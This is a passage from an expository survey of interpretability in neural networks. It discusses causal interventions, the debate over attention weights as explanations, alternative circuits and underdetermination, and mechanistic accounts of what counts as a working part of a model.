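*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) tested a wide range of common intervention methods and found that they often produce internal states outside the network's natural distribution. This can be harmless if the state is unusual only in ways that later layers ignore. The paper calls a case pernicious when the unusual state activates a hidden pathway. Suppose a sentiment model contains a component that is inactive on every real review but responds to unusually long vectors by pushing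 the verdict toward negative. A researcher adds a vector that she believes represents harshness, the sum is unusually long, and the verdict turns negative. This is the result she predicted, but it came from a component that plays no part in the model's ordinary verdicts. The paper constructs artificial examples of such false confirmation, as well as cases in which the intervention changes the network's behavior in ways that don't appear during the test.

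Nobody has an established way to tell these cases apart in a real network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers have no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason. A state's distance from normal states isn't enough to distinguish the cases, because harmless states can also be far from normal.

Some of the 2019 results are more open than others to the objection that the intervention put the model in an off-distribution state. Most of Jain and Wallace's shuffles of attention weights hardly changed the output, and it is hard to attribute that to an off-distribution state when the model's final layer only adds up weighted scores. A large effect from overriding values deep inside a transformer needs more checking.

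### Rescaling after an erasure

When Serrano and Smith set a weight to zero, they rescaled the others to sum to 1. They could instead have left the others unchanged. The choice makes a large difference for "plot was dreadful", where the original total is −0.54.

| Word erased | Total, other weights unchanged | Total, other weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| plot | −0.60 | −1.50 |
| was | −0.54 | −0.60 |
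| dreadful | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Without rescaling, erasing "dreadful" changes the total ten times as much as erasing "plot". With rescaling, erasing "plot" changes it more. Leaving the other weights alone isolates what one weight contributes, but after "plot" is erased the weights sum to only 0.4, which a softmax never produces. Rescaling avoids this but changes every weight, so the effect can't be attributed to the weight on "plot" alone.

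The rescaled version makes more sense as an intervention on the similarity score. Lowering the score of "plot" far enough drives its weight to zero, and the softmax then raises the other weights by the same amounts as rescaling would. Those weights are now on the path from the score to the output, so the conditions for a surgical change allow them to vary. The intervention is therefore a fair test of the score's effect, but not of the effect of a single weight.

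### Controlling how much information remains

Tests that hide words can also compare explanation methods unfairly. Huang and Chan examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and blanks out the vectors of the rest. It was meant to be gentler than deleting all the low-scoring words. But a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, and so preserves more of the output. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores therefore preserved the output better, scoring 0.132 to attention's 0.052.

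Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. If the scores are attention weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and the target is one half, α is about 0.58 and the scores become 0.74, 0.26 and 0.50. The ranking of the words stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

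With this correction, attention preserved the output better than random scores did, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 for one model and 0.461 against 0.365 for the other. When the test instead removed the high-scoring words to see how much the output changed, attention and random scores performed about the same. Most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the text remained. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly. Keeping the amount of text equal makes the comparison between methods fairer, but they acknowledge that a text with blanked-out vectors may still be unlike anything the model normally receives.

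### Admitting only changes the model was trained for

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, deal with unnatural states by restricting which interventions count. They work at the AI company Guide Labs, and they define a faithful explanation by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it. If the output actually changes by Δ and the explanation predicted Δ̂, then

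|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The other condition, validity, admits only interventions that produce the kinds of altered state the model met in training.

In the film-review classifier, an intervention can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. Suppose the explanation is the list of contributions (weight times word score) and the tolerance is 0.05. It predicts that erasing "dreadful" will raise the total by 0.60. With rescaling, the total rises by 0.63, which is within the tolerance. The explanation also predicts that erasing "plot" will lower the total by 0.06, but with rescaling the total falls by 0.96. Without rescaling, every prediction is exactly right, but the intervention isn't valid unless training included weights that sum to less than 1.

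Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, that satisfies both conditions by design. It learned by restoring randomly hidden words, so an input with a word hidden resembles the inputs it was trained on. Just before the output, it also splits its computation into contributions from named concepts and a remainder, which add up exactly to the score for each possible next word. Its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

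A valid intervention may still not answer the user's question. If someone hides "waste" in "what a waste of time", a good model trained to restore hidden words can probably guess it from context, so its verdict may hardly change. The test measures how much the verdict depends on reading the word rather than guessing it. Requiring validity also rules out nearly all the attention experiments, since few developers train models to handle substituted attention weights. This requirement seems too strict for the film-review classifier, where the arithmetic shows that no new set of weights can produce an extreme total. It is more reasonable for deep networks, where nobody can check this by hand.

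### Redistributing attention in language models

The July 2026 experiment by Dangal and Shakya, which raised the attention to function words and punctuation, was also an intervention on similarity scores. Its models were autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token at a time. The researchers were testing the idea that function words and punctuation act as relays, each carrying context a short way along the sentence. If that is right, and if the relays work through attention, then more attention to them should help a model use distant context. The constant that they added to the scores, δ, enters the formula before the softmax:

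weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + B)

B equals δ for a function word or punctuation mark and 0 for anything else. The weights still sum to 1 because the change comes before the softmax. Dangal and Shakya also checked that attention had shifted before they interpreted the outputs. Without that check, a null result could mean that the intervention had failed. The rise of 16% to 24% came at the strongest setting.

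The table gives the largest effects in percentage points. A positive number means that performance fell off less with distance.

| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement (best +0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | +2.82 at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40 tokens |
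| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | −5.03 at 10 tokens |

The prediction failed in three of the four models. OPT gained an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost an average of 0.3 points at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero. The harm to the larger Llama model is hard to interpret. It was greatest with a δ of 0.1, the smallest bias tested, which raises a function word's weight relative to a content word's by only about 11%. With just two seeds, the harm could plausibly be due to chance. At the strongest setting, a δ of 2.0, the same ratio rises more than sevenfold, so some heads may have entered states they never reach in normal use.

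Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and does not drive it. They argue that function words matter through the content of their vectors. As evidence, they note that inserting commas at likely clause boundaries reduced the target word's probability much less than inserting random content words. In GPT-2, at 80 tokens, the commas lowered it by 0.007 and the random words by 0.029. They reason that a comma adds a new vector, while extra attention only reads more from vectors that are already fixed. But they applied the attention bias in every layer, so the function words' vectors also changed from the second layer on. To separate the two explanations, they would have to hold those vectors fixed while changing the attention.

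The conclusion also covers more than the intervention tested. Average attention combines the weights of hundreds of heads, so raising it requires choosing which heads to change. This bias pushed all of them in the same direction, and some may have improved the output while others made it worse. Dangal and Shakya did not try biasing only selected heads or layers, which might have had a clear effect.

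Their other evidence comes from a test in which they didn't change attention. The models had to pick out the right name from four similar facts. They argue that the results go against what one would expect from the decline of attention with distance. At 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. But attention declined less in OPT, so its higher score is what one would expect if attention mattered. Comparing distances within each model gives their argument more support. Both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although attention was far weaker at 80. Even this support is uncertain, because the longer distances also put more text between the competing facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

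## When different internal values give the same output

In "plot was dreadful", the model's attention weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give a total of −0.54. Weights of 0, 0.73 and 0.27 would give the same total, and so the same verdict with the same confidence. A heat map of the model's own weights shades "plot" most heavily, while a heat map of the alternative leaves "plot" blank and shades "was" most heavily. Much of the 2019 dispute was about whether this means that neither set of weights explains the verdict.

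### Why alternative weights are easy to find

The three weights have to meet only two conditions: they must sum to 1 and they must produce the right total. If x is the weight on "plot", every solution has the form

(plot, was, dreadful) = (x, 0.73 − 1.05x, 0.27 + 0.05x)

and any x from 0 to about 0.695 will do. The model's own weights are the solution with x = 0.6. A longer review has more weights but still only two conditions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not find it surprising that alternatives exist. Tasks with many possible answers impose more conditions. They note that random shuffling had more trouble leaving the output alone on the CNN news questions, the most open-ended task.

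The solutions for "plot was dreadful" give different weights to "plot" and "was", but they all give "dreadful" a weight between 0.27 and 0.305. The output nearly fixes the weight on the one harsh word and barely constrains the other two, a difference that a heat map does not show.

Different weights can also give the same output even when the weights matter a great deal. Suppose the weights for "dreadful tedious plot" are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the word scores are −2.0, −2.0 and 0.1. Swapping the weights on the two harsh words leaves the weighted total at −1.58, but moving 0.6 from "dreadful" to "plot" would raise it to −0.32. Finding an alternative therefore shows only that one particular change doesn't affect the output.

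### Jain and Wallace's adversarial search

Besides shuffling the weights at random, Jain and Wallace searched for what they called adversarial attention: weights as different as possible from the model's own that left the output almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ / mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ ln(βₜ / mₜ)

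Here mₜ is the average of αₜ and βₜ. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both. It is 0.34 for the two sets at the start of this section.

For each input, the search looked for k alternatives that maximized

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + (1 / k(k−1)) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

where α is now the model's own set of weights. The first sum rewards distance from those weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives. The output could move by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. An optimizer adjusted the weights step by step, with a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit.

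For many inputs, the search found alternatives with a divergence close to 0.69. In a scathing review that contains "what a waste of time", the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that these two words cannot both be responsible for the output. The search often found very different weights even when one word had originally received a high weight. The exception was again the diabetes dataset, where the search found only similar weights for patients who had the disease.

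The limit of 0.01 is much looser for confident predictions. When the probability is 0.37, it allows totals between about −0.58 and −0.50. When the probability is 0.01, it allows any total below about −3.9, because the logistic function is nearly flat there. The search can therefore succeed on a review full of harsh words just because the review contains far more evidence than the prediction requires.

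### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to Jain and Wallace's requirement that only one explanation, or a few very similar ones, can fit a given output. They reply that people offer attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. But they accept the requirement for someone who wants to understand how a model's inputs lead to its outputs.

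More simply, the alternative weights do not compete with the original ones because the model did not use them in this case. Hitchcock and Woodward's conditions require an explanation to cite values that are at least approximately true of the case, and the model did not give "was" a weight of 0.73. An investigator who traces a house fire to a faulty heater does not have to withdraw her finding because a dropped cigarette could also have burned down the house.

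She would have a problem, though, if the house would have burned the same way whatever the heater did. This is the more serious point in Jain and Wallace's results. They conclude that nobody can infer that the model made its prediction *because* it attended to the input in a specific way. That is right for the exact pattern of weights, but a broader feature of the pattern may still have mattered, such as "dreadful" having more than a quarter of the weight.

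### Differences between random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked how different two sets of attention weights have to be before the difference is surprising. To find out, they trained eight models that differed only in their seed, the number that determines a model's random starting parameters, and compared the models' attention weights on the same inputs.

The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, the short sentences from film reviews, but varied a lot on the diabetes dataset for patients without the disease. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the large divergences Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive, because ordinary retraining also changes the weights a lot.

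A critic of attention could use the same result. If the heat map for a hospital note depends on the random seed, a doctor should not use it as a guide to which words indicate the absence of diabetes. The map could still accurately show which words one model took information from.

### Models trained to attend differently

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's own attention component might rate the weights they found as unlikely. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained one rival model per dataset to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different words. For each input, training minimized

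TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

where a is the rival and b the original. TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes is just the difference in the probability of either class. KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on attending differently. The table shows the rivals with the best F1 scores among those whose average JSD from the original was at least 0.4.

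| Dataset | F1, original | F1, rival | Average difference in output | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

On IMDB, the rivals performed about as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the divergence to 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, and to 0.691, almost the maximum, with an F1 of 0.888. But on the diabetes data, raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered the F1 to 0.690, slightly below that of a model with equal weights.

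Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results partly support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think Jain and Wallace's method, which searches separately for each input, considerably exaggerates how easy it is. In one review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", that method put all the attention on a single incidental word, while the trained rival still gave several words weights above 0.1.

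If a rival model's encoder copied the content of "dreadful" into the vector at "was", and the model then attended to "was", a heat map that shaded "was" would accurately show where the model read from. The original model's heat map could be just as accurate. The experiment shows that neither the task nor the outputs determine the attention weights, but it does not show that any model's heat map is wrong.

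### Weights as guides for a simpler model

To test whether ordinary and adversarial weights are equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to guide a simpler classifier. It processes each word without seeing its neighbors, then averages the results using weights the experimenters impose during both training and testing. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
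|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with weights from the ordinary recurrent model than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with adversarial weights, except on the anemia data. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telltale words in that dataset are hard for an adversary to avoid, and the adversarial weights were indeed closer to the ordinary ones there.

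The diabetes figures exaggerate the contrast, because the adversarial model, which was trained to attend very differently, had already fallen to an F1 of 0.690 itself. IMDB gives a clearer comparison. The adversarial model there scored 0.905, but the simple classifier guided by that model's weights scored only 0.700, well below its score with equal weights.

The IMDB adversary classified reviews as well as the original model, which is hard to reconcile with Wiegreffe and Pinter's interpretation that adversarial weights deprive a model of some of its understanding of the data. More likely, the adversary's encoder had moved the evidence away from the positions of the words it came from, so its weights were useful only with its own vectors. Ordinary weights, by contrast, tend to fall on words that are informative by themselves. This supports the step from a position to the word printed there,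 one of the two steps that a heat map relies on. But ordinary weights come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they may carry some information about the answer that the simple classifier could not have computed on its own.

Jain and Wallace can conclude from this evidence that an output is usually consistent with more than one heat map, even among models that perform equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter can conclude that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary and usually track informative words. These conclusions are compatible, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves caution anyone who wants attention to provide the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

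### When alternatives amount to underdetermination

Jain and Wallace found that different internal values in the same model can give the same output. Anyone can print the values the model actually used, but it is still unsettled how much the output depended on them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter built rival models with the same outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a larger example, with 30 recurrent networks that all learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units carrying this information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The same predictions don't imply the same reasoning, so one explanation doesn't have to cover all 30 networks, and someone who can look inside them can explain each one separately.

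A harder problem is that two people may agree on every number a network computed and still disagree about what the network was doing. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is not enough to decide which theory to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. We can't tell which from the total, but we could from an itemized receipt. Printing a model's attention weights is like having the receipt, so there is no underdetermination about which weights the model used.

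Some theories may remain equally well supported however much evidence comes in. Van Fraassen's example is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin reply that better instruments may later distinguish two theories that make the same predictions today. They add that one theory can have better support than another with the same predictions, for example because it follows from a more general theory that has independent evidence. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the thesis that evidence always underdetermines theory "little more than speculation". Even if he is right, evidence could still underdetermine particular theories, but this has to be shown case by case.

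*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes an apparent case of this in neural networks. Two research teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both explanations seemed valid.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases systematically. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

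Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every subset of its parts that might do the task alone. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned logic gates, such as AND and OR, to the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 536 assignments per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' values.

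Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they copied the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 ways of assigning the steps to neurons that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

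As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

The counts overstate how much some of these explanations differ. In one example, a neuron could be labeled as the OR of two earlier neurons or as a copy of the first. The first was on unless both inputs were 1, and the second was on only when both were 0. The labels disagree only if the second neuron is on while the first is off, which no input can cause. Two of the XOR algorithms in another table are the same by a standard rule of logic, apart from which state of a neuron counts as "on". Other differences are real. In that network, either of two neurons could serve as the step that checks whether at least one input is 1, so a researcher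 who reported only one of them would leave out a working copy.

### Alternative circuits in language models

Networks that compute XOR are very different from language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they ask anyone who believes this to show why. Later work suggests that the problem persists. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different ones must produce almost the same final vector. A small difference in that vector does not change the model's answer if the model favored that answer by a clear margin.

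*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained language models. Alternative subsets were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. For attention weights, the flatness of the logistic function would suggest the opposite pattern, with confident outputs the easiest to match. Results about one type of internal quantity may therefore not carry over to another.

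It is also unclear whether structurally different circuits implement different computations. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task and found structurally different circuits that implemented the same computation. But when *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the method of analysis in defensible ways, it found circuits that were not interchangeable.

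### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters.

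The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to B randomized copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that the trained network does better than chance and architecture alone would predict. The paper tested this on the language model BERT with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. Probes on every layer detected the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the network, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. A randomized network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words go with praise even if the network has learned nothing. In a test on parts of speech, probes on the middle layers did beat those on the randomized copies, so the control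 does not reject every result.

Researchers could apply the same control to heat maps by asking people to rate maps from trained and untrained models without telling them which is which. If the ratings were similar, the maps' appeal would not depend on what the model had learned. But an explanation could pass this control without being unique. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations even for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Those networks really did compute the gate, so there was a behavior to explain, and the problem was that too many explanations fit it.

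### Asking more questions of the network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions about a network. If several explanations answer those questions equally well, researchers may be able to distinguish them by adding more questions. In the paper's example, a system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Researchers who test circuits by setting everything outside them to 0 will find that A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the output.

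Now suppose they set A to 1 when the input is 0. The system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so it fails. The circuit with only A fails the matching test on B. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test, so the ambiguity came from testing too little.

The same approach works for attention weights. The model's weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give the same total for "plot was dreadful" as alternative weights of 0, 0.73 and 0.27. But if someone raises the word score of "plot" by 1 and keeps the weights fixed, the total rises by 0.6, as the model's weights imply, whereas the alternative weights imply no change. Repeating this test for each word identifies the model's weights exactly. The adversarial weights matched the originals on the output but would have failed almost every other test.

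In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell the candidates apart. Some may require putting the network into states it never enters on its own, as with the neuron that could be labeled either an OR or a copy. Both labels fit everything the network does without intervention.

### Whether simplicity can choose

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the "explanatory virtues", properties they take to be reliable signs of truth. They give three measures: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They acknowledge that these measures can rank the same explanations differently.

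Even the number of parts in an algorithm depends on what counts as one part. One XOR algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether both inputs are 1 or neither is, then negates the result. If "not" counts as a separate step, the first takes four steps and the second takes five. If "not both" and "neither" each count as one step, both take three.

Choosing the simplest explanation can also give the wrong answer. In the example with two nodes, the smallest circuits that reproduce the output contain only A or only B. No rule that treats the nodes alike can choose between these circuits, and each leaves out half of the system. For "plot was dreadful", someone who preferred the fewest nonzero weights would choose 0, 0.73 and 0.27 over the weights the model used. Simplicity is a good guide to truth only if the process that produced the network tends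 to make it simple, but training often leaves redundant copies in place.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine called preferences for simplicity pragmatic, but he didn't separate them from evidence, because he thought that responding to evidence consists of following such preferences. Separating the two is still useful for neural networks, because researchers can run another experiment far more easily than in most sciences. Two of the other virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasize give researchers reason to run more experiments. A fruitful explanation succeeds on data that nobody used to construct it. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change to it would lose more accuracy than it gains in simplicity. The explanation that the model rejected a film because of "waste" is easy to vary if "was" would fit the output just as well, and it becomes harder to vary once it also has to predict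 what happens when someone edits the review.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network contains its own explanation, which researchers can extract by matching its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. This test is stricter than the one Jain and Wallace used in their search, but it does not guarantee a single explanation. When Méloux and colleagues tested intermediate steps, many explanations passed. Even if there is one true account of what a network does, researchers still need evidence to identify it.

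Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. When several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. These explanations often agree on something useful. Someone who knew only the word scores and the total for "plot was dreadful" could not tell whether the model had attended more to "plot" or to "was", but could be sure that "dreadful" received between 27% and 31% of the attention weight.

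## Being a working part of a mechanism

A person can know that "dreadful" received about 30% of the attention, and that the verdict would have been positive without it, and still not know how the model got from the review to the verdict. One school in the philosophy of science holds that an explanation must also describe that process. A biologist who disables one neuron and finds that a worm no longer backs away from a touch has found a difference-maker. On this view, she can explain the behavior only once she knows how that neuron, other neurons and the muscles produce it together.

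### Entities, activities and gaps

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. When one neuron signals to another, the entities include neurotransmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. The parts must also be in the right places and act in the right order. Machamer and colleagues stress activities because a part has effects only through what it does, as when penicillin cures pneumonia.

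A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. If A leads to B and B leads to C, each "leads to" must stand for an activity that someone can specify. Machamer and colleagues call a description that still has gaps a mechanism sketch.

Numbers in a computer are less obviously entities than molecules are. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) treats a network's neurons as mathematical abstractions of parts of the hardware, and operations such as the softmax as activities. On that reading, the film-review classifier's attention layer is a mechanism whose description has no gaps, because the formula specifies every step. But the description includes every number in the layer, so it doesn't show which of them matter to a particular verdict.

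### Telling a working part from a bystander

Most systems contain parts that have nothing to do with a given behavior. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a mental task, but Carl Craver argued in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that this rise is not part of the mechanism for performing it, because preventing the rise would not stop anyone from doing the task. Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism's working part and the behavior of the whole constitutive relevance. Craver's test for it, mutual manipulability, has three conditions:

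- X is a part of the system S.
- Some change to what X does changes what S does.
- Some change to what S does changes what X does.

Craver counts a part as irrelevant to a mechanism's behavior if an experimenter can't change either one by changing the other. If she can do so in only one direction, the test doesn't settle whether the part is relevant.

Critics say that nobody could meet the third condition. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes their objection that a part and its whole cannot be manipulated independently, as a surgical intervention requires. To intervene surgically on the worm's backing away, an experimenter would have to affect the neuron only by way of the backing away. But the neuron's firing is one stage of the backing away. Any change to the whole behavior includes a change to some of its parts, so better instruments would not help.

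Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters don't intervene on the whole. An experimenter taps the worm's head, the input to the process, and measures what happens at later stages. Craver and colleagues therefore replace the old test with four conditions that together are enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism. The table applies them to a touch neuron in the worm and to the attention weight on "dreadful".

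| Condition | Touch neuron | Weight on "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the part while giving the input changes the output | The worm is tapped but doesn't back away | With a weight of 0, the verdict is positive |
| Stimulating the part produces the output | Current in the neuron makes the worm back away | Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 makes the verdict negative |
| The part is active when the input produces the output | A tap makes the neuron fire | The model gives "dreadful" a weight of 0.3 |
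| The activity is similar in all the experiments | The artificial firing resembles the natural firing | The artificial weight of 0.3 is the one the model computed |

The last condition rules out misleading evidence. Extreme stimulation can kill the touch neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair never makes the neuron fire that fast, so the effect of the extreme firing rate is not evidence of how the neuron contributes to ordinary behavior. The same concern applies when researchers force a network into an internal state it never enters on its own.

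In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that the new test treats being a part as a kind of causation, whereas Craver meant to describe a separate relation. They also point out that failing the test doesn't show that something is not a part, so the test can't exclude bystanders such as blood flow. Their alternative uses the impossibility that made the old test fail. A part belongs to the mechanism if it is in some set of parts, none of them redundant, such that nothing can change the whole behavior without changing at least one part in the set.

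The first complaint matters little for neural networks, since someone who asks why a model gave an output usually wants the causes that lie between input and output. The second matters more. Craver and colleagues accept that their test misses some genuine parts. Removing one kidney barely affects the blood because the other compensates, much as a transformer's backup heads compensate for a head that is removed. The test also misses a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed fitting in which the pedals' spindle turns. Pedaling wouldn't move the bicycle without the bracket, but no change to the bracket will drive the bicycle forward. A network's learned parameters are like the bracket because they stay fixed while the model runs. An attention weight is more like the spindle because it changes with the input, as the spindle moves when the rider pedals.

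Baumgartner and Casini also describe a case that passes all four conditions when it should not. The input affects a part only under some background conditions, and the part affects the output only under others. Suppose an attention head responds to names only in long prompts and influences the answer only in short ones. A researcher who observes the head on long prompts and disables it on short ones could conclude that it carries names from prompt to answer, though it never does. Researchers can avoid this mistake by observing the head and intervening on it with the same prompts, while blocking other routes to the output.

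### What an attention weight depends on

The weight on "dreadful" easily passes the test. If the other two weights keep their ratio, the verdict is negative as long as "dreadful" has more than about 4% of the attention. The weight on "plot" fails the test. Setting it to zero changes the probability, but increasing it makes a negative verdict less likely, and above about 94% the verdict becomes positive.

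If what we want to explain is instead the exact probability, "plot" does pass. Craver and colleagues hold that there are mechanisms for the things a worm does, but no mechanism of the worm itself.

An attention weight can therefore be a working part, but its activity is to multiply a value vector, and a heat map leaves the vector out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the two together. In a transformer, each head transforms the vector x at a position into f(x), using its value and output matrices, and adds α f(x) to its result. They replaced the weight α with the length of this vector:

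‖α f(x)‖

Earlier researchers had found that many heads in the language model BERT put large weights on special tokens, such as the marker between two sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors at these tokens were short, so they added little to the heads' output. In a translation model, the lengths also yielded reasonable alignments between source and target words. A length doesn't show in which direction the content pushes the output, so it supplies only part of what a heat map leaves out.

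Large language models often put a great deal of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called these tokens attention sinks and suggested that they absorb surplus attention harmlessly, since a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and a later word 0.1, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 4. Their contributions then have lengths of 0.09 and 0.4. A heat map of the attention weights would shade the first token nine times as strongly as the later word, though it contributes less than a quarter as much.

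The sink does affect the head's output. Removing the first token from this head and rescaling the weights raises the later word's weight to 1 and increases its contribution tenfold. Xiao and colleagues found something similar in real models. Performance collapsed when a long text pushed the first tokens out of the model's memory, and it largely recovered when they kept four of them. Replacing those four with line breaks worked nearly as well. The weight on a sink is a working part of the mechanism because it keeps the head's output small, but the shading on the first word doesn't show that the word was important.

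Other parts of a transformer also affect what a weight does. Earlier layers may have copied content from one position into the vector at another, and later layers may amplify or cancel whatever the head adds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that when researchers disable attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect of disabling a head therefore combines what the head did with how the rest of the network compensated.

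### Inside an induction head

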